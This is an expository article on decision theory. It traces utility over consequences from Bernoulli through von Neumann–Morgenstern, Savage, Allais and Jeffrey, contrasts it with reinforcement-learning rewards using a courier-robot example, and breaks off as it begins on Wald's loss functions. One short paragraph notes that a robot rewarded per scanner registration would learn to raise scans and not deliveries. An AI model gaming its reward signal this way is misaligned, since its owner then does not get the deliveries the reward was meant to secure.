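# Reward functions and utility over consequences in decision theory

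## The parts of a decision problem

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. The standard treatment in statistics, economics and philosophy separates what an agent can do, what it cannot control, and how much it values the results. A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible result to represent how much the agent values it. The agent takes the action with the highest average utility, weighting each result by its probability. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error, uses a similar-looking *reward function*, which assigns numbers directly to situations and actions. The agent tries to maximize the expected total.

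Reward and utility look enough alike that people often use the words interchangeably, which does no harm in some problems. It causes trouble when a designer assigns numbers to a machine's actions without having decided how good the various results would be.

### Actions, states of the world and consequences

The philosopher Richard Bradley's *Decision Problems* uses the example of someone travelling to an appointment. Walking means arriving a little late. The bus requires a ticket and arrives early if traffic is light and very late if it is heavy. The *actions* are the options the person controls, walking and taking the bus. The *state of the world* is the traffic, an uncertain circumstance that the person does not control and that partly determines what happens. The *consequence* is what happens, such as arriving early after paying for a ticket. Bradley assigns the bus a utility of 3 in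 light traffic and 0 in heavy traffic, assigns walking a utility of 1 in either case, and sets the chance of heavy traffic at one half. The bus then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, compared with 1 for walking. If the chance of heavy traffic rose above two thirds, walking would have the higher expected utility.

The three-way division comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage defined an act as a rule that gives a consequence for every state of the world. For example, the act "take the bus" pairs light traffic with an early arrival and heavy traffic with a late one. Savage wrote that a consequence could be "anything at all about which the person could possibly be concerned".

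Bradley explains that Savage needed the act and the state of the world to determine the consequence completely, the probabilities of the states not to depend on the act chosen, and a consequence to be equally desirable whatever act or state had led to it. If arriving early is worse when it has cost a ticket, then the description of the consequence has to include the ticket. Once the description includes everything that matters, the utility function takes only the consequence as its input. Savage knew that nobody can really describe consequences this fully. He distinguished the "grand-world" problem, in which the description leaves out nothing of concern, from the coarser "small-world" problems that people actually write down, to which he thought his theory could still apply.

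### Lotteries and a courier robot

Suppose a courier robot must choose between two routes for one day's work. On route A, it will certainly deliver 4 parcels. Route B crosses a bridge that is open on half of all days, and the robot finds out whether it is open only on arrival. On route B, the robot delivers 10 parcels if the bridge is open and none if it is closed.

| | Bridge open (probability 0.5) | Bridge closed (probability 0.5) |
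|---|---|---|
| Route A | 4 parcels | 4 parcels |
| Route B | 10 parcels | 0 parcels |

A goal such as "deliver parcels" doesn't determine which route to choose, since both routes serve it. The robot's owner needs a preference between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over consequences. *Utility Theory*, a set of University of Toronto lecture slides, represents a lottery as a list of probabilities and outcomes. Route B is then [(0.5, 10 parcels), (0.5, 0 parcels)], and route A is a trivial lottery with one entry.

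Route B is better if we count parcels, with an expected 5 against 4. But the owner may care more about the first few parcels than the last few, perhaps because an empty day loses customers. Suppose the utility of a day is the square root of the number of parcels. Route A then has an expected utility of √4 = 2, while route B has 0.5 × √10 + 0.5 × √0, or about 1.58, so A is better. Both calculations use the same probabilities and numbers of parcels.

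The certainty equivalent of route B is the certain delivery that the owner would find exactly as good. Here it is 2.5 parcels, because √2.5 is about 1.58, so this owner would give up half of B's expected 5 parcels to avoid the uncertainty. The University of Toronto slides give a similar example with money, in which many people would value a coin toss for $200,000 or nothing at about $40,000, well below its average of $100,000. Someone who behaves like this is *risk-averse*, and the graph of their utility gets less steep as the amount grows. A *risk-neutral* person ranks gambles by their expected amount, regardless of their spread, and the graph of their utility is a straight line.

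Utilities represent a person's preferences and need not measure satisfaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines a utility function as representing someone's preferences if ranking lotteries by expected utility reproduces their own ranking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences which meet a few consistency conditions always have such a function. The owner could double every utility and add seven without changing any choice between lotteries. Taking the square root of every utility, however, would change the relative sizes of the gaps between them, which would change the choice of route.

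### From one choice to a run of choices

A working robot chooses many times a day, and each choice affects what it can do next. The usual model for this is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. At every step, the process is in a *process state*. For example, the robot may be at the depot with half its charge and six parcels aboard. The robot takes an action, and the current process state and action together determine the probabilities of the next process state and the reward. If the robot sets out for the bridge, it is equally likely to reach the far side or get stuck in front of a barrier. Given the current process state and action, earlier events make no difference. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) states this condition by making the next-state distribution independent of all previous states and actions.

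A process state differs from Savage's state of the world, and the shared word causes much confusion. Savage's states must be independent of what the agent does, and whether the bridge is open meets this condition because the robot can't affect it. But the robot's battery charge and the parcels in its hold depend largely on its actions, and an MDP is useful because it models how actions change such things.

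A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "go back and recharge whenever the battery is below 20%". The *history* of a run, often called a trajectory, is the sequence of states and actions so far, such as depot, load, drive to the bridge, barrier, turn round. The *reward* is the number the agent receives at one step, perhaps 1 whenever it hands over a parcel. A reward that depends only on the latest step is a *Markov reward*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the run.

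In many problems later rewards count for less. A *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay; the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a compounding multiplier. With steps of a day and a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that earns 4 a day for three days has a return of 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 10.84, where plain addition would give 12. Writing γ for the discount factor and r for the reward, the standard objective is to find the policy that maximises the expected value of

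r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Control engineers use much the same mathematics but usually minimise costs rather than maximise rewards. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) writes the objective both ways, defining a reward as a negative cost. If a minute on the road has a cost of 1, its reward is −1, and the best policy is the same either way.

### Two senses of "reward"

In some decision-theory texts, a reward is a prize, the thing received, and its value is specified separately. DeGroot's (2004) *Optimal Statistical Decisions*, a reissue of a 1970 textbook, begins its chapter on utility with a section called "Preferences among Rewards" and later has one called "The Utility of Monetary Rewards". The second heading would make little sense if the reward were already the measure of value.

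*Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Dimitrakakis, 2014), a set of course notes that cites DeGroot, follows the same usage. Its prizes include concert tickets, and its utility function takes a prize as input and returns a number. The notes also include a choice of routes, in which one road takes 10 minutes when clear and 30 in heavy traffic, and the other takes 15 or 25. Each "reward" is a travel time, so a reward of 30 is worse than a reward of 10. This is sensible for a prize, but a reinforcement learner trained to maximise these numbers would favour longer journeys.

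Yet in lecture slides from a few months earlier, *Decision making under uncertainty*, Dimitrakakis (2013) introduces reinforcement learning with the goal "Maximise total reward during the agent's lifetime". This uses reward in the second sense, as does David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, where the agent observes its state, receives rewards and has to work out how to accumulate as much reward as possible. In this sense, the agent maximises the sum of the rewards themselves, and no utility function is applied afterwards to correct them.

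This decides the courier's route. If ten parcels are treated as a prize, the owner can apply a square root, or any other function, before comparing A with B. If the reward is one per parcel, the learner compares an expected 5 with an expected 4 and takes the bridge, even if the owner would have preferred four certain deliveries to a robot that comes home empty every other day. Writing "one per parcel" therefore commits the robot to risk neutrality about parcels, whether or not the designer was thinking about risk. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* puts the standard objective under the heading "Risk-Neutral RL", which is accurate if the neutrality is understood to be towards the reward numbers. The robot's attitude to risk in parcels depends on how the designer turned parcels into numbers.

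Risk neutrality may be the right choice. According to the University of Toronto slides, a straight line approximates most people's utility well over small ranges, and for a firm with hundreds of robots on separate bridges, one robot's empty day matters little. Insurance relies on buyers and insurers having different attitudes to risk. In an example from the University of Warwick (2017), a buyer whose utility is the square root of money prefers to buy a policy that loses money on average, and the insurer, which judges by expected money, is willing to sell it. A one-robot business is closer to the buyer's position.

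The owner of that business can fix this by putting the square root into the reward. If the robot is credited at the end of the day with 2 for four parcels and about 3.16 for ten, it chooses route A. If it must be credited after each delivery instead, the first parcel should earn 1, the second about 0.41, the third 0.32 and the fourth 0.27, which again add up to 2. The reward for a delivery then depends on how many came before it, so the process state has to include the day's count for the reward to stay Markov. The designer also has to work out the utility of a whole day before setting the reward for a single parcel.

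How much curvature would it take to change the route? *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) borrows from economics a family of utility functions with an adjustable degree of risk aversion. With ρ for that degree and C for the amount, the formula is

U(C) = (C^(1−ρ) − 1) / (1 − ρ), with ln C in place of it when ρ = 1.

At ρ = 0 this is a straight line, and at ρ = 0.5 it gives the same choices as the square root. For the courier, the two routes tie at about ρ = 0.24, so even an owner half as risk-averse as the square root implies (ρ = 0.25) would narrowly choose A. When ρ is 1 or more, a day with no parcels is infinitely bad, so no bridge with any chance of being closed is worth trying. In the paper, the amounts are rewards used to train a language model, and the curve is meant to make very low scores count for more and already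 satisfactory ones count for little.

Another approach keeps the step-by-step rewards unchanged and applies a utility function to the return. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) proves that, for smooth utility functions and bounded rewards, such agents become risk-neutral as the run goes on. By then the rewards already collected are a fixed amount, the discounted remainder is small beside it, and a smooth curve is nearly a straight line over a small enough range. So if an owner used a curved utility function to make the robot cautious, the robot would become less cautious over time.

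It is also hard to infer utilities from choices. A dispatcher who sends the robot along route A may value parcels by the square root of their number, or may value every parcel equally but give the chance of an empty day more weight than its probability warrants. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) argues that methods that learn a reward function from people's preferences between robot behaviours can confuse what people value with how they treat uncertainty, because these methods assume expected utility.

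The courier example is small enough that its owner could do the whole calculation on paper. Most designers of artificial agents cannot list every consequence, let alone assign each one a utility, so they assign numbers to actions and situations, which they can observe. This raises the question of when they are justified in doing so without first stating a utility over consequences. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is the claim that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a received scalar signal. If it is true, designers could be justified in a very wide range of cases, but it does not specify which signal they should write.

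Another question is what an agent built on such numbers pursues. If the robot gets a reward of 1 whenever its scanner registers a delivery, training increases the number of scans, but its owner wants parcels to reach customers.

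## Utility over consequences, 1738–1965

### Bernoulli and the St Petersburg game

Early writers on probability valued a gamble at its average payout. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli thought this rule led to bad decisions. In a 1738 Latin paper, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), he described a very poor man with a lottery ticket that has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli thought the man would be wise to sell it for 9,000 ducats, although its average payout is 10,000, and that a rich man would be unwise to refuse to buy it at that price. The odds and the prize are the same for both men, so the difference must come from what the money would do for each of them. Bernoulli therefore proposed averaging the utility of the possible results instead of the money.

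To turn this into a calculation, he supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. With x for wealth, y for utility and b for a constant, this is

dy = b dx / x, which gives y = b log(x/a)

for someone who starts with wealth a. Doubling a fortune then adds the same utility whatever its size. Suppose two players each own 100 ducats and stake 50 on a fair coin toss, so that each will end up with either 50 or 150. By Bernoulli's rule this prospect is worth √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats, so both lose about 13 by agreeing to a game that is perfectly fair in money. Bernoulli also applied the rule to insurance. In his example, a Petersburg merchant is shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles, 5 ships in 100 sink, and cover costs 800 rubles against an average loss of 500. The merchant should buy it if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and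 an insurer should sell it only if he owns at least 14,243.

The example that started him off came from his cousin Nicolas. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Each further toss is half as likely and pays twice as much, so every toss adds half a ducat to the average:

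½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

The expected payoff is infinite, but Nicolas said that any reasonable man would gladly sell his place in the game for 20 ducats. With logarithmic utility, the game is worth exactly 2 ducats to Paul if he owns nothing, about 3 if he owns ten, about 4 if he owns a hundred and about 6 if he owns a thousand. Bernoulli also quoted a 1728 letter by the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer, who had reached much the same idea. Cramer used the square root of money as utility, as in the example where the courier robot chose route A, and got a value of about 2.9 ducats. He also tried treating any amount above 2²⁴ ducats (about 17 million) as worth no more than 2²⁴, and got 13 ducats.

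The logarithm makes the average utility of this game finite, but the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that it fails to do so if the prizes grow fast enough. If heads on toss n pays e^(2ⁿ) ducats, the logarithm of the prize is 2ⁿ, the chance of winning it is 1/2ⁿ, and the average utility is infinite again. Only a utility function with an upper limit, such as Cramer's capped one, keeps the average utility finite in every such game.

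Bernoulli himself noticed a different kind of exception. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value that gain more than a poorer man would. Bernoulli set such cases aside as rare, but they show that a sum of money does not fully describe a consequence, since the prisoner is comparing freedom with imprisonment.

Bernoulli also gave no reason for averaging utilities. He replaced money with utility in the old expected-value rule and kept the rest, so someone could accept his utility curve and still ask why the spread of utilities shouldn't matter too. The first satisfactory answer came two centuries later.

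### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave that answer in 1947, in the second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They started from a person's preferences between lotteries and looked for conditions under which those preferences would behave like a comparison of averages. Write L ≽ M if lottery L is at least as good as M, L ≻ M if it is strictly better, and L ~ M if the two are equally good. Write pL + (1−p)M for a lottery that leads to L with probability p and to M otherwise. The four axioms are:

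1. Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
3. Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, there is some probability p at which pL + (1−p)N ~ M.
4. Independence: for any N and any p above 0, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N.

Continuity rules out consequences so bad that no odds can compensate for them. The owner with logarithmic utility violates it, because a day without parcels is infinitely bad for this owner, who would not accept even a tiny chance of one in exchange for more parcels. The independence axiom does the most to justify averaging. Suppose a coin toss leads to N on tails and to a choice between L and M on heads. If the coin lands heads, the fact that tails would have led to N seems to be no reason to choose either L or M.

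Given the axioms, we can build the utility function by questioning the courier's owner. Her worst day has no parcels and her best has 10. We assign these the utilities 0 and 1. To find the utility of 4 parcels, we offer her a choice between 4 parcels for certain and a lottery with probability p of 10 parcels and otherwise none. She takes the lottery when p is 0.9 and the certain 4 when p is 0.3. By continuity, there is a value of p at which she finds the two equally good, and this value is the utility of 4 parcels. If her preferences are those of the square-root owner, it is about 0.63 (√4 divided by √10).

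Suppose a third route delivers 10 parcels with probability 0.3, 4 with probability 0.5 and none with probability 0.2. By independence, we can replace the 4 parcels with the lottery she finds equally good without changing how much she likes the route. The route then becomes a lottery between 10 parcels and none, with a chance of 10 equal to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.63, or about 0.62. We can reduce every route in this way to a single chance of the best day. She prefers the higher chance, so she ranks route A (0.63) just above the third route (0.62) and both above route B (0.5). The chance of the best day is also the route's expected utility, so a person who satisfies the axioms behaves as if she were maximising average utility. The argument works for any set of consequences, and later authors have applied it to the whole histories of a machine's run.

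The choice of 0 and 1 for the two extremes was arbitrary. Had we chosen 7 and 27, the same question would have given 4 parcels a utility of about 19.6. What her answers fix is the ratio

p = (u(4) − u(0)) / (u(10) − u(0)),

and the only changes that preserve every such ratio, and the direction of preference, are of the form u′ = αu + β with α positive. This is what "unique up to a positive affine transformation" means. Temperature scales are related in the same way.

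It therefore makes no sense to ask how many times better 10 parcels are than 4. The answer is about 1.6 on the first scale and 1.4 on the second. We also can't compare two people's utilities, because each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. Someone who cares about other people can have a utility function that includes their welfare. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

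Philosophers still disagree about what utility is. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes realists, who think that utility measures something psychological such as strength of desire, from constructivists, who treat it as a convenient summary of preferences. On the constructivist view, route A has a higher utility because the owner prefers it, not the other way around, and if her preferences violate the axioms, she has no utility function.

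### Savage derives the probabilities as well

This construction requires known probabilities. They are easy to work out for a roulette wheel, but the courier's owner may have only a hunch about the bridge. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy had argued that a person's willingness to bet reveals how probable she thinks an event is. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that Savage combined this work with von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and derived both probability and utility from preferences. His result became a standard justification for the subjective prior probabilities of Bayesian statistics.

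Savage's person has preferences between acts, not lotteries. One of his main postulates, the *sure-thing principle*, takes the place of the independence axiom. His example is a businessman considering whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy it without knowing who will win. Formally, if two acts have the same consequences whenever an event E does not happen, replacing those consequences with other shared ones must not change the person's preference between the acts. The businessman's argument would fail if buying the property could swing the election, which is one reason Savage needed states that do not depend on the act.

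Savage derived probability first. Suppose the owner can bet on the bridge being open or on a coin landing heads, for the same prize. If she prefers to bet on the bridge, she considers an open bridge more probable than heads. Another postulate requires her to make the same choice for any other prize, so that the choice reflects her beliefs and not the prize. These comparisons only rank events by probability. To get numerical probabilities, Savage assumed that she can divide the states into events as improbable as we like, such as particular long sequences of coin tosses, so that we can measure the probability of an open bridge against them.

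Once every event has a probability, events can do the work of von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, and the utilities follow in much the same way. Savage proved that a person who satisfies his postulates has exactly one probability function p over states, and a utility function u over consequences that is unique up to a positive affine transformation, such that she prefers the act f with the higher value of

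Σ p(s) × u(f(s)),

where s runs over the states and f(s) is the consequence of f in state s. (The sum is for finitely many states. The general version uses an integral.)

Savage's proof is long because he assumed no probabilities at the start. In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter proof by assuming some. In their model an act leads, in each state, to a lottery with known odds. They compared the states to a horse race, where people form their own opinions of the odds, and the lotteries to roulette wheels, where everyone agrees on them. To mix two acts, we mix their lotteries state by state, so the independence axiom applies directly. Beliefs are then easy to measure. If the owner finds "10 parcels if the bridge is open, otherwise none" exactly as good as a wheel with a 0.5 chance of 10 parcels and otherwise none, her probability for the open bridge is 0.5. But the model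 again assumes objective probabilities, which Savage had wanted to avoid.

### Allais's gambles

The economist Paul Samuelson was slow to accept that rational choice had to follow expected utility. According to *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a sentence in a 1950 letter from Savage finally persuaded him. Savage wrote that any sane person would prefer action II to action I if action I never has a better consequence than action II and has a worse one in some possible event. Hardly anyone would dispute this when the consequences are final results. But critics reject the extra step needed to derive the independence axiom from it, which is to let the "consequence" of an event be another gamble and assume that its value doesn't depend on what would have happened in other events.

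Allais (1953) attacked it with an example in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque*, a paper subtitled as a critique of the "American school". Suppose someone draws one of 100 tickets, with prizes in millions of francs.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Gamble 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

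Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because they would rather be certain of a fortune than take a 1% risk of getting nothing. They also prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because a 10% chance and an 11% chance feel almost the same and 500 million is far more than 100 million. No utility function allows both preferences. The first means that u(100) is greater than 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0). Subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

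0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

The second preference requires the opposite inequality. The table also shows the conflict with the sure-thing principle. Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12–100, as do gambles 3 and 4. On tickets 1–11, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 is identical to gamble 4.

Savage replied that the common preferences are a mistake. He admitted in *The Foundations of Statistics* that he too had been drawn to gambles 1 and 4. After laying out the tickets in this way, he decided that tickets 12–100 should make no difference and changed his mind about the second pair. But in an experiment that Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky published in 1974, people went on violating the principle after reading the argument for it. This is strong evidence against expected utility as a description of how people choose. It is weaker evidence about how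 they ought to choose, since people can persist in an error, though it undermines any claim that the principle is self-evident.

Another reply keeps the axiom but describes the consequences differently. Someone who draws ticket 1 in gamble 2 has given up a guaranteed 100 million and may regret it. In gamble 4, she would probably have got nothing anyway. If "nothing, after giving up a guaranteed fortune" is worse than plain "nothing", the zeros in the table stand for different consequences, and preferring gambles 1 and 4 is consistent with expected utility.

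But this reply can be used to excuse any preferences. Thoma describes the same problem for someone who prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. Relabelling one a as "a when the alternative is b" and the other as "a when the alternative is c" removes the cycle. Several philosophers have therefore proposed limits on relabelling. John Broome would distinguish two outcomes only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. Philip Pettit would require them to differ in some quality that the person cares about. Broome's rule probably allows regret to distinguish outcomes, but it requires a prior judgement about which preferences are reasonable, which the axioms were supposed to make unnecessary.

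The remaining option is to give up independence. In the theory from the philosopher Lara Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, a cautious person starts from the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. Suppose this function squares the probability, and the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 million are 0, 1 and 2. Gamble 1 is then worth 1, and gamble 2 is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1, or about 0.99. Gamble 3 is worth 0.11², or about 0.012, and gamble 4 is worth 0.10² × 2, or 0.02. This gives Allais's pattern without appeal to regret.

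But the same person's choice depends on when she makes it. She chooses gamble 1 over gamble 2 in advance. If she then learns that her ticket is among the first eleven, she will want to switch, because she now values a 10/11 chance of 500 million at about 1.65 and a certain 100 million at 1. If her ticket is one of the others, the two gambles pay the same. So she prefers gamble 1 beforehand, even though neither piece of news would make her prefer it. Defenders of such theories can answer that a sensible person makes a plan and sticks to it. Whether this answer is good enough is still disputed, and the case for independence depends largely on whether it is.

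### Consequences that exist in only one state

Describing the regret as part of the consequence conflicts with another part of Savage's theory. His derivation of utility assumes that every consequence has a *constant act*, an act that leads to that consequence in every state of the world. This assumption is reasonable enough for a sum of money, but Gaifman and Liu show in *Context-dependent Utilities* that it fails in Savage's own examples.

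In one of Savage's examples, someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. If it is good and he adds it, the consequence is a six-egg omelet. The constant act for this consequence would have to produce a six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg were rotten. In another example, a person must buy either a tennis racquet or a bathing suit before a picnic, without knowing whether it will be near water. Because the value of a bathing suit depends on where the picnic is, Savage insisted on describing consequences more fully, such as a refreshing swim with friends. But then the constant act would have to provide a refreshing swim even at a picnic with no water. Thoma's example is an act that makes someone very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow. Completeness requires the person to have preferences about all such acts.

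The problem gets worse when the description of a consequence includes the act, as in "nothing, after giving up a certain fortune". Savage's method assumes that we can combine consequences freely, so it requires a person to rank an act that leads to this consequence on some tickets and to "a certain fortune" on the others. No such act could exist, since the fortune would be both certain and given up. The theory requires a consequence to include everything the person cares about, but also to be separable from the circumstances in which it came about, so that we can imagine it in any state. The more we put into the description to meet the first requirement, the harder it is to meet the second.

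Gaifman and Liu repair part of the theory by showing that two constant acts, one better than the other, are enough for any problem with finitely many events, acts and consequences. For any act f that falls between the two, there is an event E such that f is exactly as good as getting the better constant act if E happens and the worse one if it doesn't. The utility of f is then the probability of E. The same method gave 4 parcels a utility of 0.63, but here it measures whole acts, so nobody has to imagine the omelet in a state where it couldn't occur. One could also replace every consequence with a sum of money, which is easy to imagine receiving in any state, but Gaifman and Liu reject this because the theory's appeal was that it could handle things other than money.

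### Beliefs and values that choices cannot separate

Even where constant acts are available, their consequences may be worth more in some states than in others. *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987), which Jacques Drèze printed as an appendix to a paper of his own, describes a man whose beloved wife needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. Given a choice between winning $100 if she survives and winning $100 if a coin lands heads, he would bet on her survival, because money would mean little to him without her. Savage's method would wrongly imply that he thinks her survival more probable than heads. Savage acknowledged the difficulty but suggested that one could still contemplate the wife dying in the medical sense and yet being restored to her husband in good health. Such a constant act would require a miracle, and it is hard to see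 how a real person's choices could reveal a preference about it.

Suppose the courier's owner thinks the bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, with probability ½ each, and values a day at the square root of the number of parcels. Suppose we then change the probabilities to ¼ for open and ¾ for closed, and multiply her utilities by 2 if the bridge is open and by ⅔ if it is closed.

| | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
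|---|---|---|
| Original probability | ½ | ½ |
| New probability | ¼ | ¾ |
| Factor applied to every utility | 2 | ⅔ |
| New probability × factor | ½ | ½ |

Route A had an expected utility of ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2. It now has ¼ × 4 + ¾ × 1.33, which is still 2. Route B had about 1.58 and now has ¼ × 6.32 + ¾ × 0, which is still about 1.58. The same is true of any other route, because expected utility depends only on the product in the bottom row. We can switch to any new probabilities q without changing the expected utilities, as long as none is zero, by multiplying the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s). An owner who thinks the bridge is as likely to be open as closed, and values parcels equally in both cases, therefore makes the same choices as one who thinks it has a ¾ chance of being closed and cares three times as much about parcels when it is open.

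Savage's postulates rule out some dependence on the state. A person who prefers a racquet to a bathing suit in one state and the reverse in another violates them. But multiplying all the utilities in a state by a positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the postulates allow it. As Edi Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out, the uniqueness of Savage's probabilities therefore depends on the unstated assumption that a constant act has constant utility. Anscombe and Aumann's roulette wheels do not remove the need for this assumption, because the same factor multiplies the value of every wheel in a given state.

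In a 1990 paper, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used currencies to show how arbitrary that assumption can be. Suppose a dollar buys 300 yen in one state and 100 in the other, and someone bets as if dollars had the same value in both states and each state had probability ½. She will be indifferent between winning 300 yen in the first state and 100 yen in the second, because each is worth a dollar. An observer who assumes that yen have constant value will conclude that her probabilities are ¼ and ¾, while one who assumes that dollars do will conclude that they are ½ and ½, and her bets give no reason to prefer one currency to the other.

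The difference between the two descriptions doesn't affect the choice of route, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what a person believes. It also matters once an action can change the state, because the two descriptions then lead to different choices. Suppose the owner always uses route A and could pay for maintenance that makes the bridge more likely to be open. On the first description, route A is worth 2 whether the bridge is open or closed, so the maintenance is worth nothing to her. On the second, route A is worth 4 when the bridge is open and 1.33 when it is closed, so raising the chance of an open bridge by 0.1 is worth about 0.27.

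Drèze concluded that a person's choices reveal her probabilities only for events she can influence. Robert Nau preferred to ask people what they believe rather than infer it from their choices. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, argues that such influence is sufficient for identifying probabilities but, under certain assumptions, not necessary, and that theories without the independence axiom suffer less from the problem than expected utility does. He does not claim that this rescues the project of inferring beliefs from behaviour. Separating belief from value exactly, as Savage promised to do, requires information that ordinary choices do not contain. A loss function specifies directly how bad each action is in each state, so it does not require a consequence whose value stays the same across states.

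### Jeffrey's alternative

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped most of Savage's structure in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), with mathematics by Ethan Bolker. Acts, states and consequences all become *propositions*, statements that may be true or false, such as "the robot takes the bridge" or "the bridge is open". Every proposition has a probability and a *desirability*, which is how welcome the news of its truth would be. Jeffrey allowed the consequence to be simply the conjunction of the act and the state, as in "the robot takes the bridge and the bridge is open". The desirability of an act A is

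des(A) = Σ P(S | A) × des(A and S),

where S runs over the states and P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A.

The conditional probability makes a difference whenever the probability of a state depends on the act. Thoma considers spending a year living on a boat, which is worth 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it isn't, while staying at home is worth 100. Suppose the boat has a 40% chance of being seaworthy overall, but a 60% chance if she lives on it, perhaps because she would keep it in repair. The overall probability gives the boat an expected value of 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 20 = 92, so she should stay at home. With the conditional probability, the value rises to 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 20 = 128, and she should go. Savage would have had her redescribe the states until they no longer depended on what she did, whereas Jeffrey's formula works with the states as she first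 described them.

Jeffrey's theory also doesn't need constant acts. His agent needs preferences only about propositions that could be true, so she never has to consider a six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg. The act can be part of the consequence without contradiction, so consequences can include regret, broken promises and the price of a bus ticket. When X and Y cannot both be true, the desirability of "X or Y" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities. A coarse description of the possibilities therefore gives the same answer as a detailed one, if she has judged the coarse propositions correctly. The philosopher James Joyce considers this a major advantage over Savage's theory, which doesn't guarantee it for the simplified problems that people actually solve.

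One objection to Jeffrey's theory is that it gives the agent probabilities for her own acts while she is still deciding what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi argued that such probabilities make no sense, and Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that deliberation often needs them. A more familiar objection is that good news is a poor guide to action. People who see a doctor are more often ill than people who don't, so learning that one is about to see a doctor is bad news, but staying at home does not make anybody healthier. Causal decision theorists keep the form of Jeffrey's formula but replace P(S | A) with a probability that reflects what the act would cause.

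Preferences also determine probabilities and utilities less fully in Jeffrey's theory than in Savage's. For example, if exactly one of two propositions, X and Y, is true, and each has probability ½, with desirabilities of 1 and −1, then "X or Y" has desirability 0. We can multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 − d/2, where d is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same amount. X then has probability ¼ and desirability 2, while Y has probability ¾ and desirability −⅔. Their average is still 0, and X still ranks above Y. The averages and rankings of all other propositions are also preserved, as long as no desirability reaches 2. The courier's bridge example used the same numbers, ¼ and ¾ with factors of 2 and ⅔.

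In general, many pairs of probabilities and desirabilities represent the preferences of Jeffrey's agent equally well, with the desirabilities related by transformations of the form (αd + β)/(γd + δ). If her desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, the probabilities become unique, but this allows gambles like Menger's again. Joyce adds a separate relation, "more likely than", with its own axioms, instead of deriving beliefs from preferences alone. He obtains a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

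## Losses and rewards written directly on actions and states, 1939–1985

### Wald's loss functions

Before von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage derived utilities from a person's preferences, statisticians had begun to write similar numbers down directly. In a 1939 paper, the mathematician Abraham Wald treated testing a hypothesis and estimating an unknown quantity as two cases of one problem, in which someone must choose an action without knowing the state of the world. He took as given a number for how bad each action would be in each state. Statisticians call this number the *loss* and write it L(s, a), for state s and action a. The idea had precedents, and Neyman (1956) credited the "cost function for faulty judgments" to Laplace and then Gauss.

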